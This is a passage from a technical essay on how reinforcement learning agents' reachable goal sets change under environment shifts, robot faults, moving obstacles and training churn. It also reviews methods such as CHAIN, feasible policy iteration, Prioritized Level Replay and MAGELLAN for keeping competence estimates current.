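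At a threshold of 50 per cent, the set would not have changed. But lowering the threshold doesn't always help. Suppose the set contains every room the robot has any chance of reaching, and the door opens once in a hundred attempts. If the door then stops opening altogether, the shift is only 0.01, but the robot loses 60 rooms. It would lose the same 60 rooms if the door had opened only once in a million attempts. Therefore, no bound on the number of lost goals can shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

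Storing each goal's best success probability, instead of just a list of attainable goals, makes it possible to tell which goals will stay in the set after a small change. A success counts only once, so the value at any step is at most 1, and the argument above bounds the drop in probability by $\varepsilon H$. With 20 steps and a shift of 0.01, no probability falls by more than 0.2, so any goal whose stored value is at least 0.2 above the threshold stays in the set. Goals closer to the threshold may leave it, and many may leave together if they depend on the same passage.

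A locked door is harder to deal with because it completely changes the outcome of trying to go through, so $\varepsilon=1$ and the uniform bound is uninformative. The effect on the set then depends on where the change happened. Rooms that the robot can reach without the door are as attainable as before, and the rest become unattainable. An average measure of model error could easily fail to reflect this loss. In a model with 10,000 state-action pairs, a locked door might change only one pair, for an average shift of 0.0001, yet make 60 per cent of the goals unattainable.

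### Trimming and padding an old set

Ships, aircraft and robots move continuously, so control engineers bound the distance between trajectories instead of a shift in probabilities. El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik (2022), in *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics*, use such a bound to correct a reachable set after a fault. They assume that engineers had plenty of time to compute the original set during the design stage, but that a damaged vehicle has only moments to adjust it.

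The vehicle doesn't need to know exactly what has gone wrong, but it does need certain limits:

- At any state and for any control, the new rate of change differs from the old one by at most a known amount.
- The new set of available controls lies within a known Hausdorff distance of the old one.
- There is a known limit on how fast two trajectories from the same starting point can separate.

The dynamics must also be Lipschitz, which means that a change in the state changes the rate of motion by at most a proportional amount. The set of controls and the set of starting states must each be closed, bounded and connected.

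El-Kebir and colleagues use these limits to compute a margin $\eta(t)$ for each coordinate. For every trajectory of the undamaged system, the damaged system has one from the same start that stays within this margin up to time $t$. They get an inner estimate of the new set by removing every point of the old set that lies within the margin of its boundary. They get an outer estimate by expanding the old set, with a larger margin because the proof uses a cruder limit on the difference between the controls. If the only change is a loss of some controls, the old set is already an outer estimate, since the damaged system can't reach any state that the undamaged one couldn't.

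One example is a 45-metre ship sailing at 5 metres per second, whose rudder range falls from 25 degrees either way to 20. In the ship model, the lost 5 degrees change the turning acceleration by about 0.03 degrees per second squared. After 3 seconds, the turning rate can therefore differ by at most about 0.09 degrees per second and the heading by about 0.14 degrees. The heading error grows with the square of time, much as the earlier bound does with the horizon, because an error in the turning rate keeps adding to the heading. In the simulation, the quality of the trimmed set declined little over the 3 seconds.

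The method did worse when the ship also slowed by 5 per cent, because the true set then shifted as well as shrank. The margin can only trim the estimate, so it had to trim enough from all sides to be safe. The estimate therefore left out a large part of what the ship could still reach.

El-Kebir and colleagues also tested a made-up system with five coordinates, cutting each control's range from $[-1,1]$ to $[-0.9,0.9]$. After 0.25 time units, the trimmed set kept 58 to 88 per cent of the true new set's length, depending on the coordinate. Using the same margin in every direction, as in their earlier work, kept only 19 to 53 per cent. In another five-coordinate system, the uniform margin removed everything in two coordinates, while separate margins kept 67 and 72 per cent. The computation needed for the separate margins grows only linearly with the number of coordinates, which is their main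 advantage for use on board.

The trimming guarantee can fail if the new set has a hole, although the paper presents the method as valid for sets that aren't convex. Suppose a boat starts somewhere on a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre and can travel up to 1 kilometre in any direction. Its reachable set is the full disc with a radius of 2 kilometres. If the engine then fails, the margin is 1 kilometre, and trimming the disc leaves a region around its centre. But the boat is still on the circle and can't reach the centre. The proof compares the sets one coordinate at a time, and a hole doesn't show up in a set's projection onto an axis. Trimming is safe if the new set is convex, and padding is safe even if it isn't.

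Obstacles often create holes, and they also break the method's other assumptions. A robot that hits a wall stops abruptly, so its dynamics are no longer Lipschitz. A delivery robot faced with a locked door needs a new map, because treating the closed passage as a bounded change in the dynamics wouldn't help much. The bound would have to be as large as the robot's speed. At 1 metre per second, the margin after a minute would be at least 60 metres. If the robot starts from a single point, that is as far as it could have travelled, so trimming would leave practically nothing.

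### Obstacles that move

A robot can also have an outdated safe set when its own dynamics haven't changed. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation from Technische Universität Berlin, explains safe sets with a robot driving straight at a wall. If the robot is at distance $p$, approaches at speed $|v|$ and can brake at a rate of at most $\bar u$, it needs

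$$p\ge\frac{v^2}{2\bar u}.$$

A robot moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the wall, it is safe, and its safety value function equals 1, the distance in metres that would remain after it stopped.

Now suppose that the obstacle is a cart coming towards the robot at speed $c$, and that the cart won't stop. The robot has to brake and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the cart approaches. The speed it has to shed is $|v|+c$, so the condition becomes

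$$p\ge\frac{(|v|+c)^2}{2\bar u}.$$

If the cart moves at 1 metre per second, the robot needs 4.5 metres. The function stored for a stationary wall still gives a value of 1 at 3 metres, but the correct value is $-1.5$. At that distance, the robot will hit the cart in about 1.3 seconds even if it brakes as hard as it can. The error grows quickly with the cart's speed. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 8 metres.

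A fresh measurement of the cart's position doesn't correct this error, because the stored function leaves out the cart's speed. If the robot also relies on a position that is half a second old, it places the cart half a metre too far away, which adds to the error.

Moving obstacles also undermine a common guarantee in model predictive control. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. To stay safe beyond the end of the plan, it requires the last planned state to lie in a safe set. If the set is fixed, there will always be another acceptable plan, because the controller can drop the step it has just taken and add one that keeps the robot in the set. Derajić points out that this argument fails when the set changes between steps. Suppose the plan ends exactly 2 metres from the obstacle at 2 metres per second, on the edge of the safe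 set for a wall. If the obstacle is 10 centimetres closer at the next step, the old plan ends outside the set, and there may be no other acceptable plan. Each set therefore has to be compatible with the next, which isn't guaranteed by each set being safe on its own.

Derajić notes that computing a new value function for every scene the robot observes would take too long, so he trains neural networks in advance to produce a safety function from the current observation. In several of his methods, this function is the measured distance to the obstacles minus a nonnegative correction that the network learns. The predicted safe set therefore never includes a detected obstacle, however wrong the network is. But if the correction is too small, the set can still include states from which the robot has no time to stop.

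For moving obstacles, one of Derajić's methods uses predicted motion, and another uses each obstacle's position and motion relative to the robot. In simulations and in tests on ground and aerial robots, these methods avoided collisions better than methods based on geometry or hand-designed rules, especially when obstacles moved or the robot planned only a short way ahead. Derajić's methods still assume a model of how obstacles move, so if a cart accelerates more sharply than the model allows, a state can look safe when a collision is already unavoidable.

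## How fast does the set change while the agent is learning?

Every training update can change the agent's reachable set, even if the environment stays the same, though training cannot change the best-case reachable set. An agent learning to play video games may go through ten million updates. If each one changed the agent's reachable set noticeably, an estimate made at one checkpoint would be useless within minutes.

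### Improvement, transfer and interference

An update is meant to improve the agent at whatever it has just practised. A practised goal enters the set when the agent's competence on it rises above the threshold. The same update can also change how the agent pursues goals it was not practising. Researchers call this transfer when the agent gets better at one of these goals and interference when it gets worse. Interference can remove goals from the set that the agent used to attain reliably.

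Both side effects occur because a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate their size. When the network learns from a state $s$ and action $a$, its value estimate for some other state $\bar s$ and action $\bar a$ changes by about

$$\alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a).$$

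Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\delta$ is the gap between the estimate for $(s,a)$ and its training target. The product of the two gradients measures how much the two estimates depend on the same parameters. If the agent kept a table with a separate entry for each state and action, this product would be zero for any two different entries, and practice on one goal would not affect the others.

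A delivery robot might practise the route to room 12 using a network that takes the destination as part of its input. An update raises the estimated value of turning left at a junction by 1. Because the network shares parameters across destinations, the update also raises the value of turning left there on the way to room 40, by 0.5. If the robot had preferred to turn right on that route by less than 0.5, it now turns left. It can then find room 40 if the room is on the left, but goes the wrong way if the room is on the right.

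### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often updates change an agent's preferred action. They studied agents that estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate, which is called the greedy action. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the change at a state $s$ is the total variation distance between their action probabilities:

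$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\lvert\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\rvert.$$

For greedy policies, this is 1 in states where the preferred action changes and 0 in the others, so its average over states is the share of states where the preferred action changes.

The study used two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games, with three training runs per game. R2D2 has a larger network with memory, and it learns from 192 copies of the game at once. Both agents keep an older copy of their network to stabilise learning. Schaul and colleagues compared the current network with the older copy when the copy was exactly one update behind, using states from the agent's stored experience.

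A single update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and about 6 per cent for R2D2. At roughly 10 per cent per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of states.

Specialists had expected slower change. Schaul and colleagues informally asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original DQN agent, how many updates it takes for the preferred action to change in 10 per cent of states. The answers ranged from one to a million, with a median of 1,000, while the measured number was about one.

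Schaul and colleagues then looked for the cause of churn. Giving the agents more redundant buttons, beyond those many Atari games already have, hardly affected it, and most changes were not between equivalent actions. Churn also stayed high when the training data came from a fixed policy, and when the agent learned from actual returns instead of its own changing estimates. It fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear part. It also fell with a learning rule that widens the gap between the best action and the second-best. They concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state and action.

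These early measurements come from two value-based agents on one family of games. Tang and Berseth later found churn on simulated robots in PPO, TD3 and SAC, three widely used algorithms that train a separate policy network. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that face a series of changing tasks and found that churn gets worse as an agent loses plasticity, its ability to learn new things.

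### Why churn is not a decay rate

An agent can keep a top score throughout the last quarter of a ten-million-update run, which contains 2.5 million updates. This suggests that 5 per cent churn is not a 5 per cent loss of attainable outcomes per update, since at that rate less than 1 per cent of the original set would remain after 100 updates.

Schaul and colleagues explain this with what they call a policy's null space, the set of all policies that have the same value as that policy in every state. This set can be large because in many games no action matters at some moments, such as when a character is falling, and there are often several routes to the same place.

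For example, suppose a robot has to get from one corner of a four-by-four grid of junctions to the opposite corner, three blocks east and three blocks north, in six moves. East and north are equally good at nine of the 15 junctions before the goal. The robot's preference could switch at all nine after every update, a churn of 60 per cent, and it would still arrive in six moves.

Just one switch can also remove most of the set. In the earlier example of a robot with 60 rooms behind a single door, an update that makes the robot turn away from the door puts all 60 out of reach. If the robot distinguishes 10,000 states and the update changes its action only at the door, churn is 0.01 per cent. Since heavy churn can leave the set unchanged, the amount of churn doesn't determine how much the set changes.

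The Atari scores don't prove that the set stayed the same either. An agent could keep its score while losing the ability to reach some part of the game that it no longer needs. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that separate training runs with similar returns can produce agents that behave differently and fail in different ways. Their method made the policies from separate runs up to a hundred times more alike across 18 simulated control tasks, without lowering performance. A large part of the difference in actions therefore didn't affect the average return, although they compared separate runs rather than successive updates of one agent.

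Measuring how fast the set itself changes requires testing the agent on a range of goals at several checkpoints. Some learning agents do a version of this by tracking their own competence as they train.

### How value churn and policy churn feed each other

Changes that are harmless one at a time can still build up. Tang and Berseth define churn more broadly than Schaul and colleagues, as any change in a network's output for inputs that were not in the training batch. They distinguish value churn, in the estimated values of actions, from policy churn, in the actions themselves, and describe a cycle between the two:

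1. An update on one batch shifts the value estimates for states outside the batch.
2. The agent trains its policy towards actions with high estimated values, so the shifted estimates pull it towards the wrong actions. This training also changes the policy in states outside its own batch.
3. The value network's next training targets depend on the actions the policy would now choose, so the errors in the policy enter the next round of value estimates.

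Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect of churn. It can also defeat PPO's limit on how far each round of training may change the probability of an action. PPO checks this limit only for states in the current batch, so the policy can move well beyond it in other states.

CHAIN, the proposed remedy for churn, penalises changes to the network's outputs on a second batch of data that the agent is not currently learning from. It reduced churn and usually improved results. With networks four times the usual width, PPO's average return rose from about 3,010 to 4,920 on a simulated four-legged robot, and from about 3,000 to 4,830 on a simulated humanoid. On one of the hardest maze tasks, however, the version that penalises policy churn scored 27, against 30 without the penalty, a difference within the margin of error.

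CHAIN improves learning by removing some churn, which seems to conflict with Schaul and colleagues' finding that churn helps an agent explore. When their agent acted with a copy of its network that was refreshed only every 120,000 frames, it did worse in some games. When they also removed random exploration, performance often collapsed. But refreshing the copy about once every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit. DoubleDQN apparently churns far more than exploration requires, which would explain why removing some of the churn can still help.

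The main danger for the reachable set is that it shrinks suddenly after a long period of little change. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a run in Four Rooms, a small grid world, in which PPO lost what it had learned at around iteration 80. PPO had changed its policy based on poor early value estimates, and the new policy avoided the regions where the agent could have collected the data to correct them. The paper's alternative keeps the main policy fixed while another policy gathers data, and updates the main policy only once the value estimates have settled. In its Four Rooms run, the first policy stayed fixed until round 30, so until then learning could not make an estimate of that policy's reachable set outdated.

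Loss of plasticity stops the set from growing. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two standard value-based agents, DQN and Rainbow, could lose the ability to learn when their tasks kept changing. Replacing the networks' activation function reduced this problem but did not stop new learning from interfering with old.

Churn also affects any estimate of reachability that is itself a neural network, so the estimate can change a great deal while the set stays the same. In *SUN*, which presents a method for choosing exploration goals, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) warn that learned reachability values shift so quickly during training that an agent choosing a new goal at every step may act almost at random.

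### What stored policies guarantee

An agent can still attain every point in Dima and colleagues' inner estimate, however much it has learned since the estimate was made, if it can still run the reference policies and the environment hasn't changed. This is because the expected Totals behind the estimate depend only on those policies and the environment.

In the depot example, the upper end of the estimate $[2,7]$ comes from a reference policy that averages 7 parcels. If further training ruins the robot's current policy, so that it always takes the tunnel with the small load and averages 2, the robot can still average 7 by loading the stored reference policy. If training instead teaches it to deliver 10 parcels, the old estimate is still a correct inner estimate but leaves out everything between 7 and 10.

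The same argument works for goals above a threshold of competence. If $R_j(c)$ is the set for checkpoint $j$, an agent that can load any of its checkpoints up to number $k$ has the set

$$R_0(c)\cup R_1(c)\cup\dots\cup R_k(c),$$

which can only grow as $k$ increases. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.9, the first checkpoint attained goal A and the later one attained goal B. An agent with both checkpoints attains A and B, provided it knows which checkpoint to use for which goal.

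The guarantee requires keeping the policies themselves, not just a record of their values. If training has overwritten the network that averaged 7, that average describes a policy the agent no longer has. The old policy also needs the same observations, actions and step budget as before, so an update to the robot's camera software could invalidate the estimate even if nothing in the building has changed. Whoever runs the agent must also let it return to an old policy.

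Storing reference policies is rarely an obstacle for small agents. R2D2's network has 5.5 million parameters, which take up about 22 megabytes at four bytes each. With two metrics, an estimate needs three reference policies, which take up about 66 megabytes.

Storing a policy does not correct the original estimation error. If a checkpoint passed a 90 per cent threshold by luck, the goal is still wrongly on the list a year later. But because the stored policy doesn't change, people can combine new trials with old ones to reduce the error. This is harder with a policy that is still learning, because the older trials tested an earlier version of it.

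### A region that grows with every iteration

Keeping old policies would be unnecessary if each new policy could do everything the previous one could. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this kind for avoiding failure.

A policy's feasible region, $X^\pi$, is the set of states from which the policy never breaks a safety constraint. The maximum feasible region, $X^*$, contains every state from which some policy can stay safe. $X^\pi$ corresponds to the agent's reachable set, and $X^*$ to the best-case set. As *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out, a state can satisfy the constraints now and still lie outside a policy's feasible region. The earlier robot, driving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres away, is safe under a policy that brakes at once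 but not under one that waits a second first.

Yang and colleagues represent the region with a feasibility function, which is zero inside the region and positive outside it. One version is $F^\pi(x)=\gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the policy first breaks a constraint and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the function is 0.73 if the first violation is three steps away, 0.04 if it is 30 steps away, and zero if there is none.

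Each iteration computes the current policy's returns and its feasible region, and then updates the policy by two rules. Inside the region, the new policy takes the action with the best return among those that lead to another state in the region. Outside it, the new policy takes the action that makes the feasibility function as small as possible, which in this version means putting off the violation for as long as possible. The theorem says that for successive policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots$

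$$X^{\pi_k}\subseteq X^{\pi_{k+1}}\subseteq X^*,\qquad \lVert F^{\pi_k}-F^*\rVert_\infty\le\gamma^k\,\lVert F^{\pi_0}-F^*\rVert_\infty,$$

where $F^*$ is the smallest feasibility function any policy can have. The region never loses a state, because the new policy never takes an action that leads out of it. The second inequality also shows how fast the region grows. With the version of $F$ above, after $k$ iterations the policy can go at least $k$ steps without a violation from any state in $X^*$. In an environment with $n$ states, $n$ iterations are therefore enough to reach the whole of $X^*$, because a path that has lasted $n$ steps without a violation must have started to repeat itself.

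Under these conditions, a correct old estimate of the region remains a correct inner estimate for every later policy. But the environment must stay the same and have finitely many states and actions, and each action must have a single certain result that is available to the algorithm. The algorithm must also store the policy, the returns and the feasibility function in exact tables. The theorem covers only avoiding failure, so a policy trained for one reward may stay safe everywhere and still lose the ability to attain some other goal.

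For larger problems, Yang and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks, so an update for one state can change the policy in others. They also treat a state as feasible if its estimated $F$ is below 0.1, instead of requiring zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, this would include a state from which the policy breaks a constraint after 230 steps. They argue that a log-barrier penalty in the training objective preserves the region's growth. However, the penalty applies only to sampled states, so other states could still enter or leave the region.

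The trained policies nevertheless broke no constraints on four simple control problems, including lane keeping and a small quadrotor, when tested from a grid of feasible starting states. Snapshots taken during training showed the region growing towards the maximum, although it could have shrunk for a while between them. On four robot navigation tasks with many more variables, violations were close to zero, but the paper claims strictly zero violations only for the simpler problems.

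Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, recover part of the guarantee without exact tables. Ordinary policy iteration improves steadily when it can store every value exactly, but approximation errors can make it oscillate or get worse. Their algorithm maintains an estimate $f_k$ that never decreases and never exceeds the true value of the current policy $\mu_k$:

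$$f_j\le f_k\le Q_{\mu_k}\qquad\text{for all } j\le k.$$

The policy may get worse, but its value can't fall below any earlier estimate. If the reward is 1 for achieving a goal and 0 otherwise, the estimate is also a lower bound on the probability of eventually achieving that goal. Once a goal's estimate passes the threshold, the goal would therefore stay attainable through all later training. The proof requires a fixed environment, a suitable starting estimate and an exact solution to a constrained optimisation problem at each step. In experiments with deep networks on simulated robots, the guarantee no longer strictly held, but the estimates often rose almost steadily and were frequently below the measured returns.

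A feasible region can also grow because the agent learns more about its environment. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies an agent that starts with a rough model, which gives a set of possible next states for each action. The agent takes an action only if it can remain safe from every possible next state. As it collects data, it narrows down these possibilities and can show that more actions are safe, so its feasible zone grows. The proof that the zone only grows assumes that the true next state is always among those the model allows, and that similar states and actions have similar results. Without such continuity, the agent could learn nothing about what lies outside the zone from data collected inside it. The zone is an inner estimate that grows while the best-case set stays fixed. If the floor becomes slippery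 after the agent has collected its data, the true next state may no longer be among the predicted ones, and the zone may include actions that lead to a crash.

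## How do learning agents keep estimates of their own competence current?

Some learning agents, which researchers call autotelic, choose their own practice goals. Such an agent learns little from a goal it has already mastered or from one far beyond it, so a common rule is to practise the goals on which its competence is changing fastest. Gaven and colleagues define learning progress on a goal as the competence the agent would gain from further practice. Nobody can measure this in advance, so agents use the change over the last $k$ episodes instead:

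$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi^t}(g)-\mathbb{P}_{\pi^{t-k}}(g).$$

The absolute value of this difference is called absolute learning progress. An agent that uses it to choose goals returns to those it is forgetting as well as those it is learning, because a fall in competence from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as much as a rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

To apply the rule, the agent must estimate its competence on every goal. The goals whose estimates pass a threshold make up its estimated reachable set. The method that takes the least work is to update a goal's estimate only when the agent attempts that goal. But practising one goal can also change the agent's competence on others, through transfer or interference. As in the earlier example, practising the route to room 12 can make a delivery robot turn the wrong way for room 40. If the robot had found room 40 in 19 of its last 20 attempts before that practice, its estimate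 for room 40 is still 95 per cent. If the same practice has taught it the way to room 13, where it used to fail, its estimate for room 13 is still zero. Because neither estimate has changed, the robot detects no learning progress on either goal and has no reason to try them again.

### Testing every goal

The direct way to keep estimates current is to pause training at intervals and test the agent on every goal. With enough trials, this detects both transfer and forgetting, but the amount of testing grows with the number of goals.

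Gaven and colleagues built a text game, Little-Zoo, to study the problem. A goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the objects in the scene, and the game has nearly 20 million such combinations. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a herbivore and feed the herbivore to the lion cub, which takes at least ten actions. Of the goals sampled for the experiments, 80 per cent are impossible, usually because the scene lacks something the agent needs, and only about one in a thousand involves growing a carnivore.

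Testing each of 25,000 goals just once after every 1,000 training episodes would add 1.25 million test episodes to a training run of 50,000 episodes. With 100,000 goals, it would add 5 million. A single trial shows only success or failure, so a usable estimate would require several times as many test episodes. Gaven and colleagues judged this too much testing to run.

The experiments tested the agent on groups of goals instead of on every goal. An expert sorts the goals into five groups, and the agent attempts 2,048 randomly chosen goals from each group after every 1,000 training episodes. The number of test episodes doesn't depend on the number of goals, but it still totals 512,000, about ten times the number of training episodes. Testing a tenth as often would make the two numbers roughly equal, but the estimates could then be up to 10,000 training episodes old.

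### Averaging recent attempts

An agent can estimate its competence from the outcomes of its practice, without extra tests. In the version Gaven and colleagues tried, the agent keeps its last 100 outcomes on each goal. It averages the newer 50 to estimate its present competence and the older 50 to estimate its past competence.

This works badly when there are many goals. If an agent spreads 500,000 episodes evenly over 25,000 goals, it attempts each one only 20 times and never fills a buffer. Even a full buffer reacts slowly. If competence jumps from 0 to 1, the newer average takes 45 more attempts to reach 0.9. Chance also makes the two averages differ, by about 0.08 on average when competence stays at 0.5, and the agent can mistake this difference for learning progress.

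Pooling the outcomes of similar goals gives the agent more data and captures transfer within each group. But it assumes that practice in one group doesn't affect the others, and it hides differences within a group. Someone also has to know how to group the goals. Gaven and colleagues gave this method the game's hidden categories and put all the impossible goals in a separate group. They say the method would have failed completely if each category had mixed possible and impossible goals.

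Robots have even fewer attempts to average. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) let a Boston Dynamics Spot robot choose which skills to practise between jobs. One skill was sweeping toys off a table into a bin, and the robot sometimes had to carry out 19 other skills to get into position. The robot periodically used its experience to relearn settings such as where to grip an object. It tried each skill so few times between these updates that the latest attempts alone couldn't give a reliable estimate of its competence.

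Kumar and colleagues considered fitting a statistical model of competence over time, but in preliminary experiments a simple sliding window over past attempts did at least as well. A longer window reduces noise but includes more attempts by policies the robot no longer uses.

### Revisiting goals by age

An agent can also deliberately return to goals it hasn't tried for a long time. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) does this with agents that learn a video game by playing many levels, each with a different layout. The agent scores each level by how much it could learn there. It updates a level's score only when it plays that level, so the scores of neglected levels become outdated as training changes the agent's policy.

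The agent therefore chooses some levels by the age of their scores. If it has played $c$ episodes in total and last played level $i$ in episode $C_i$, the age-based probability of choosing that level is

$$P_C(i)=\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}.$$

Suppose there are three levels, which the agent last played 10, 50 and 90 episodes ago. The ages add up to 150, so the probabilities are 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. The agent mixes these with a second distribution, $P_S$, which favours levels with high scores:

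$$P(i)=(1-\rho)\,P_S(i)+\rho\,P_C(i).$$

Jiang and colleagues call $c-C_i$ the level's staleness, but it measures only the age of the score. A score can stay accurate for a long time, or policy churn can soon make it wrong.

Even a small $\rho$ matters, because the score-based part strongly favours the top level. At the setting that worked best, the probability $P_S$ of the level with rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^{10}$. If the oldest of the three levels has the lowest score, score-based sampling alone would choose it about once in 59,000 replays while the ranking stayed the same, but with $\rho=0.1$ the agent chooses it about once in 17.

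Jiang and colleagues tested the mixture on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels per game. With $\rho=0.1$, agents scored 28 per cent higher on new levels than agents that chose their training levels uniformly at random. Agents that used only scores ($\rho=0$) or only age ($\rho=1$) did considerably worse than those that chose at random. Setting $\rho$ to 0.3 also helped on Procgen, though less than 0.1 did, and worked best on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds.

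These results don't show that age-based sampling keeps estimates of competence current. The scores measure how wrong the agent was about its returns, so a level it always fails can score as low as one it has mastered. Jiang and colleagues also added age-based sampling to a rival method that scores levels by the slope of recent returns, which is much closer to learning progress, but that method worked best without age-based sampling.

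Revisiting goals by age needs no separate tests, since the agent also learns from each visit, but the time between visits grows with the number of goals. With $\rho=0.1$, age-based sampling returns to each of 200 levels about once in 2,000 replays, and would return to each of 25,000 goals about once in 250,000.

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also mixes in age-based sampling, with a weight of 0.6. It scores a level by how far one training update on that level would move the policy's parameters. It revisits old levels mainly to stop the agent from forgetting them, whereas Jiang and colleagues revisited them to refresh their scores. A practice visit does both, so it can change the competence it measures.

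Agents trained with PACE solved an average of 83 per cent of episodes on 12 unfamiliar mazes, compared with 70 per cent for Prioritized Level Replay. But Yuan and colleagues don't report results for different weights on age-based sampling, so it isn't clear how much it contributed.

### Learning to predict competence

Gaven and colleagues' own method, MAGELLAN, trains a model to predict the agent's competence on a goal, partly from its results on similar goals. It works as follows:

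1. The agent stores the goal and outcome of each of its last 5,000 training episodes.
2. A separately trained copy of the agent's language model reads a goal, and a small network turns the model's internal representation into a probability of success, $C_\theta(g)$. Training adjusts both parts to fit the stored outcomes.
3. The agent saves the predictor's weights after each update and keeps the last 100 versions. It runs the newest and oldest versions on the same goal and takes the difference:

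$$\widehat{\mathrm{ALP}}(g)=\lvert C_{\theta_t}(g)-C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\rvert.$$

If the agent learns to grow carrots, the predictor can also raise its estimate of the agent's competence at growing tomatoes. Saving the predictor's past weights instead of its past predictions lets the agent compute what it would have estimated at that time for any goal, even one it hadn't yet seen.

The predictor trains on recent outcomes more often than on old ones. The chance of drawing an outcome is proportional to its position in the buffer, counting from the oldest, so the newer half supplies three quarters of the training data. The outcomes drawn are still about 1,700 episodes old on average, so the estimates lag behind the agent's current competence. Gaven and colleagues keep some older data because it smooths fluctuations in the agent's learning.

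The prediction can change even when the agent's competence doesn't, because the predictor is learning too. At the start of training, it gives every goal a probability of success of about 0.5. As it learns that a goal is impossible, its estimate falls towards zero, and the agent records learning progress of up to 0.5 although its true competence was zero throughout. This is the earlier problem of telling staleness from estimation error from two estimates alone.

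The predictor also has to learn which goals are alike. When Gaven and colleagues kept the predictor's language model frozen and trained only the small network, the agent got no further than growing plants. With the full method, which also trained the language model, the model learned to group goals by what the agent had to do, and many of the impossible goals by which object was missing.

### How accurate is the predictor?

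To test the predictor, Gaven and colleagues trained the agent for 50,000 episodes with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals. They used the group tests, which require many episodes, as the reference. The predictor was about as accurate as averages over expert groups and needed no test episodes. Per-goal averages were less accurate.

Gaven and colleagues also rate the predictor as accurate as testing every goal, but they didn't run the per-goal tests and assumed that those tests would have no error. The comparison also averages each method's estimates over whole groups, so if the predictor overestimated competence on some plants and underestimated it on others, the errors could cancel out.

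A longer experiment, with 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes, tested whether the estimates helped the agent choose what to practise. Among the methods without expert groups, only the predictor brought the agent to a success rate of at least 90 per cent in all four categories of possible goals. An agent with expert groups learned faster, mainly because it could avoid the impossible goals.

During these runs, Gaven and colleagues also tested the agents on goals kept out of training. The table shows the average gap between predicted and observed success rates.

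| Unseen goals | Learned predictor | Per-goal averages | Averages over expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

A per-goal average has no data on a new goal, so the agent's estimated competence on it is zero. This estimate happens to be correct for growing carnivores, because the agents that used this method never learned to do it.

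The predictor's mean error was 0.11, but its error was much larger on the hardest goals. Both the predictor and the expert groups overestimated how well the agents' skill with familiar carnivores would carry over to new ones. An overestimate of 0.3 would turn a true competence of 0.6 into an estimate of 0.9, so at a threshold of 0.9 the goal would wrongly count as reachable. Such errors matter most to someone who wants to use the predictor's estimate as an agent's internal estimate of its own competence.

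### When all the goals change at once

Gaven and colleagues then stopped one training run at ten points, 50,000 episodes apart, and replaced all the goals with ones they had kept aside. From each point, they continued training for another 50,000 episodes with each method of choosing goals, and repeated this with eight random seeds.

At the first point, after 50,000 episodes, the agent could grasp objects and grow plants but was making no progress on anything else. The predictor therefore had no progress to carry over to the new goals, and the agent found something to learn sooner with expert groups. After 150,000 episodes, the agent was learning to grow carnivores. The predictor classed the new carnivore goals as similar, and the agent kept learning about as well as it did with expert groups.

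At later points, the agent had mastered nearly everything. When it used per-goal averages or chose goals at random, its success rate dropped after the swap and didn't recover within 50,000 episodes. With the predictor or expert groups, its success rate stayed high. The agent's skills were still useful after the swap but its records were not, and the practice that followed damaged those skills.

All ten points come from a single training run, and the new goals belonged to the same categories and followed the same rules as the old ones. A change in the rules would be harder for the predictor to learn. If watering a seed no longer made it grow, the predictor would keep giving the agent a high probability of success at growing plants until enough failures had entered its buffer. About 1,500 episodes after the change, half of its training data would come from the new conditions, but that data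 would include these failures only if the agent had kept trying to grow plants.

Rare goals are harder to monitor for a similar reason. Late in training, the agent chooses a fifth of its goals at random and the rest by estimated learning progress. If progress on carnivores has stopped, the agent practises them mainly when it picks them at random. Carnivores make up only a thousandth of the goals, so a buffer of 5,000 episodes would contain about one random attempt at growing them, compared with about 160 at grasping. The agent could forget how to grow carnivores long before any evidence of it reached the predictor.

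### Can competence fall?

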